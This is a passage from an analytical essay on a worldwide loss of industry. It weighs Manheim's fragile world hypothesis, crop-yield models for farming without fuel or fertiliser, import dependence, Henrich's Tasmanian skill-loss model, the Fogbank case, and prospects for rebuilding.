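- A pandemic far deadlier than Covid-19 could frighten so many people away from work that grids failed for lack of maintenance.

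Past records allow an estimate of likelihood only for the solar storm, and even that estimate is very uncertain. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, the environmental scientist Florian Jehn reports a range of about 1% to 12% per decade for a repeat of the great storm of 1859, or about 10% to 72% over a century if the risk stays constant. But a storm of that size might black out only one continent, leaving the rest of the world able to help. An electromagnetic pulse would mostly affect the countries at war and their neighbours.

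Jehn argues that governments should consider such dangers together, because the chance that at least one of them happens is much higher than the chance of any particular one. This is a good reason to prepare for catastrophes in general, but it doesn't make a worldwide loss of industry likely, because some of the dangers on his list would leave factories standing. For example, a volcanic eruption as large as Tambora's in 1815 has about a one in six chance of happening this century. It would dim the sun and ruin harvests, but engineers could still make fertiliser and repair tractors.

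### The fragile world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball is an invention that would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that a civilisation could also collapse without drawing a black ball, because useful inventions come to depend on one another. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals now needs satellites, chips and distant computers. Manheim suggests that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the chance of a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will approach certainty.

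A disaster whose yearly probability never falls below some fixed level will almost certainly happen eventually. If the probability is one in a thousand each year, the disaster has a 63% chance of happening within a thousand years. This is true even if the risk stays constant, so the more interesting claim is that fragility keeps growing, which depends on six premises.

1. In at least one vital system, such as farming or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience. The best objection is that some technology improves both. Manheim accepts that computer networks can lose many machines and keep working, because engineers designed them to. But the premise needs only one vital system to go the other way.
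2. Economic growth never makes resources so plentiful that safety becomes easy to afford. In fact, people often buy more safety as they get richer, as TSMC did when it fitted dampers and anchors in its chip plants. They may still buy too little, since much of the benefit goes to others.
3. Fragility is hard to see in advance. Carmakers learned only after the 2011 tsunami that their separate suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory. But they could have found this out by asking, and a company that knows its weak point can pay for a backup there instead of making everything more resilient.
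4. People can't return to simpler systems, because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired. Yet old methods often survive somewhere. Ukraine has shown that operators can run older grids by hand, according to Jehn, in *No Place to Hide*, and the US Naval Academy has gone back to teaching navigation by sextant, as The Conversation reports. Such backups may still be too small to support everyone who relies on the newer system.
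5. Serious failures are so rare that systems become too complex to maintain or replace before one happens. This is the weakest premise, because systems that are becoming more fragile should fail more often and give people warning. Manheim's answer is that moderate spending on safety prevents small failures but not large ones, so complexity keeps growing in between. That is possible, but he has no measurements to show it is happening across the economy.
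6. Failures spread from one system to another, or many systems share a weak point. Cascades have so far faded as they spread, as the loss of sales did in Japan in 2011. Shared weak points are more worrying. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Most were working again within days, but technicians had electricity and could reach them.

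If each of the six premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%. Manheim presents the idea as a hypothesis and thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. His paper makes a good case for looking for shared weak points, but a poor case that collapse is inevitable.

### Farming without fuel or fertiliser

Food would be the most urgent problem in a long worldwide blackout. To estimate how far crop yields would fall, Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across. For each cell they collected data on yields, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, mostly from 2005 to 2015. They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat.

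They fitted an equation of this form to each crop:

ln(expected yield) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × nitrogen + *b*₂ × pesticides + *b*₃ × irrigation + *b*₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil

The equation uses the logarithm of yield, so losing an input reduces the yield by a percentage rather than a fixed number of tonnes. The researchers then replaced today's inputs with those farmers might have after a catastrophe.

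In the first year, farmers still have fuel. Stocks hold the energy equivalent of about 147 million tonnes of diesel, and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Nitrogen fertiliser falls to about an eighth of its normal level, and irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops. From the second year there is no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide. Cattle pull the ploughs, one for every five hectares, and their manure supplies about eight kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, compared with the more than 150 kilograms that a wheat field in northern Europe often gets.

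| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. Yields fall most in North America and Oceania, by about 30% in the first year and almost 48% later. In Europe and South America they fall by about 25% and then 44%. Losses in Asia and Africa change little between the two periods, averaging 32% in Asia and 26% in Africa. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%.

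These figures are probably too optimistic. The researchers had no worldwide data on seeds or farmers' skills, and many farmers buy new hybrid maize seed from specialist companies every year. The model also assumes some transport still works, and it overestimates yields where they are already low. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the loss at 60%. Yield is also measured per planted hectare, and many fields would lie empty if there were too few trained animals to plough them.

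Another weakness is that the method compares different places rather than measuring what happens when one place loses its fertiliser. Places that use little fertiliser may also have worse roads or less schooling, so the estimated effect of fertiliser could include the effects of these differences. The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which shows how unreliable its estimates for individual inputs can be.

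Even so, a loss of this size wouldn't have to starve everyone. The world harvests about three billion tonnes of cereals a year, or roughly a kilogram per person per day. A 45% loss would leave 550 grams, about 1,900 calories, if people ate all of it themselves and shared it equally. Farmers now feed much of the maize to animals, so people would have to slaughter most livestock early.

World food reserves, which typically last four to seven months, would delay a shortage. If production were 30% below normal in the first year and 45% below normal after that, a four-month reserve would cover the missing food for about 13 months, a five-month reserve for about 15, and a seven-month reserve for about 20. Restoring production could easily take longer, given how long it takes just to replace a large transformer. The calculation again assumes that countries share their food.

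### Countries that rely on imports

Few countries could feed themselves well without trade, even with industry intact. In *Gap between national food production and food-based dietary guidance*, Stehl, Vonderschmidt and colleagues (2025) compared the food each of 186 countries produced in 2020 with the amounts needed for a healthy diet of seven food groups. Only Guyana produced enough of all seven, while China and Vietnam produced enough of six. Afghanistan, Iraq, Macao, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen didn't produce enough of any.

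Survival is a much less strict test than a healthy diet and depends mostly on starchy staples, but only 45% of countries produced enough of them. Central American and Caribbean countries rely heavily on the United States for these staples. Some countries import them because it is cheaper and could grow more themselves, but not within a few months.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied the yield losses from the second phase to each country's exports to estimate the effect on trade. Most countries would lose 20% to 30% of their wheat imports, and some in Africa and Europe would lose 40% to 60%. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan that dimmed the sun would disrupt trade more, because the cold would ruin harvests in several of the largest exporting countries, while the loss of industry would spread the damage more evenly.

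The model assumes that when a country's harvest falls by 40%, its exports also fall by 40%, which seems far too optimistic. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 80 and exports 20. After a 40% loss it has 60 tonnes, and in the model it still exports 12. A real government would probably stop all exports, since its own people would already be 20 tonnes short. The danger Smith saw for small countries with hungry neighbours would then affect every importer at once.

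The countries whose farms need the fewest industrial inputs aren't necessarily the safest. Many African farmers would lose little yield because they use little fertiliser, but their yields are already low and their countries import food. Australia exports a lot of wheat, and Jehn calls it plausibly the most resilient country, but it relies on imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser. His ranking is based partly on how often 152 documents mentioned each country, so it reflects researchers' opinions more than tested ability to cope.

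### How people lose skills

If enough people survived, their prospects would depend on whether they still knew how to make things. People in Britain took almost three centuries to regain the potter's wheel after Roman rule ended. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed a general theory of such losses from the case of Tasmania (*Demography and Cultural Evolution*, 2004).

Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while mainland Aboriginal people had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these disappeared about 3,500 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago.

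In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky or have a good idea and do better. The next generation then copies the best of them. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is likely to be better. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

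Here *α* is how far the most common attempt falls short of the expert's skill, and *β* is how much attempts vary. Skill improves if the result is positive and declines if it is negative. Skill stays level at a group size of e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

If *α*/*β* is 7, a group needs about 620 people to maintain a skill. For a harder skill with *α*/*β* of 9, it needs about 4,500. A group of 4,000 would therefore keep improving at the easier skill while it gradually lost the harder one. This fits Tasmania, where people made some improvements to their simple stone tools after they became isolated but lost more complicated tools.

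Critics dispute both the evidence and the explanation. Henrich also thought that the Tasmanians had given up fishing, because fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago. But those bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, so the Tasmanians may never have fished much. Henrich replied that his model didn't depend on fishing, and that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their needs, and Henrich responded in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). Bone tools might also have become less useful as the climate warmed, if people had used them mainly to sew winter clothes.

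Studies of other societies give mixed results. On Pacific islands, larger and better-connected populations had more complex fishing gear, but among hunter-gatherers elsewhere, climate and the risk of going hungry often explain the complexity of tools better than population size does. The model's logic seems sound for crafts that people learn by watching, but one island isn't enough evidence to determine how much population size mattered.

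In a modern economy, the number of people who practise each skill matters more than the total population. Of the world's eight billion people, perhaps only a few hundred can make the mirrors for ASML's machines. Unlike the Tasmanians, they also have drawings and measurements, but written records can leave out essential knowledge.

The US government lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989, and the government later demolished the production facility. When it needed more for a refurbishment programme in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Engineers built a new facility, but the material failed its tests. They eventually found that the modern process removed an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers hadn't known the impurity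 mattered. Production succeeded in 2008, after years of delay and an extra $69 million in costs.

Fogbank shows that a rich country can forget how to make something within twenty years, even with its laboratories intact. The case is rather extreme because secrecy kept the number of experts small and the warhead needed a material that behaved exactly like the original. People rebuilding after a disaster could often accept something cruder, such as a poor copy of a tractor part that lasts only a season.

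### How many people an advanced economy needs

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people it takes to keep an advanced economy going. In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross guessed that maintaining current technology would take between 100 million and a billion people. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work that settlers on Mars would need to do with the hours they would have, and calculated that 110 people could survive there. His question was much easier, because the settlers would bring equipment with them and make only fairly simple goods.

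The estimates vary so much because they depend on how many skills an economy needs and how many workers each skill requires. If half the population works, an economy that needs 10,000 separate skills and 500 workers for each would need ten million people. With 50,000 skills and 2,000 workers for each, it would need 200 million. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth, or how many skills one person could combine in an emergency.

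Real economies offer only rough clues about how many people an industrial economy needs. The Soviet Union had almost 290 million people and made nearly everything for itself, but its computer chips were years behind American ones and it bought grain abroad. Poor planning explains part of that, so it doesn't follow that 290 million people are too few. The early industrial economy needed far fewer. Britain had about ten million people when it began to build steam engines in large numbers, although it also traded widely.

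### Rebuilding from what is left

Countries have often recovered quickly from the destruction of buildings and machines. West German industry produced more in 1950 than in 1936, and Japan's income per person was back to its pre-war peak by the mid-1950s. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that such recoveries are common because people constantly wear out and replace most of what they own, so a war mainly forces them to replace it sooner. He added that recovery is quick only if most of the population survives and is "not starved afterwards".

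Germany and Japan recovered after the Second World War with advantages that would be missing after a worldwide loss of industry. American ships brought food, fuel and raw materials, and both countries could buy foreign machines. Bombing had also destroyed less of German industry than the ruined cities suggested. Their recoveries are hopeful evidence of how much skilled people can do with outside supplies, but much weaker evidence of what people could do without them.

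Survivors would still have far more to work with than the people in Butler's thought experiment, who lost their knowledge along with their machines. The steel in use worldwide is roughly four tonnes per person. At the rate the English used iron in 1500, that would last more than two thousand years, ignoring rust. Smiths could reshape much of it with charcoal, without smelting any ore. Libraries would still hold chemistry textbooks and repair manuals, though information stored only on distant computers would be out of reach until the power returned.

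In *The Knowledge* (2014), the scientist Lewis Dartnell describes how survivors might use these remains. They wouldn't need to repeat every step in the history of technology, because they would know which ideas work. For example, they could burn seaweed to get soda for making glass and soap. They could also run engines on gas from heated wood, which powered hundreds of thousands of vehicles in Europe during the Second World War. In the 1990s, people in the besieged Bosnian town of Goražde built small water-powered generators from scrap.

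These examples make it likely that people could restore some useful technology within a few years, but not that they could restore enough to feed eight billion. Wood gas takes a lot of wood, and English ironmasters ran short of charcoal when the country had only a few million people. Dartnell himself has written that a second industrial revolution would be very difficult without coal, and miners have already taken much of the easily reached coal.

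Much would therefore depend on how soon engineers could restore part of the grid. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, but many hydroelectric plants can start on their own. Plants whose transformers survived could supply nearby towns and factories first, including any transformer factories. Engineers would have the best chance during the first year, while farmers still had diesel and workers had enough food to stay at their jobs.
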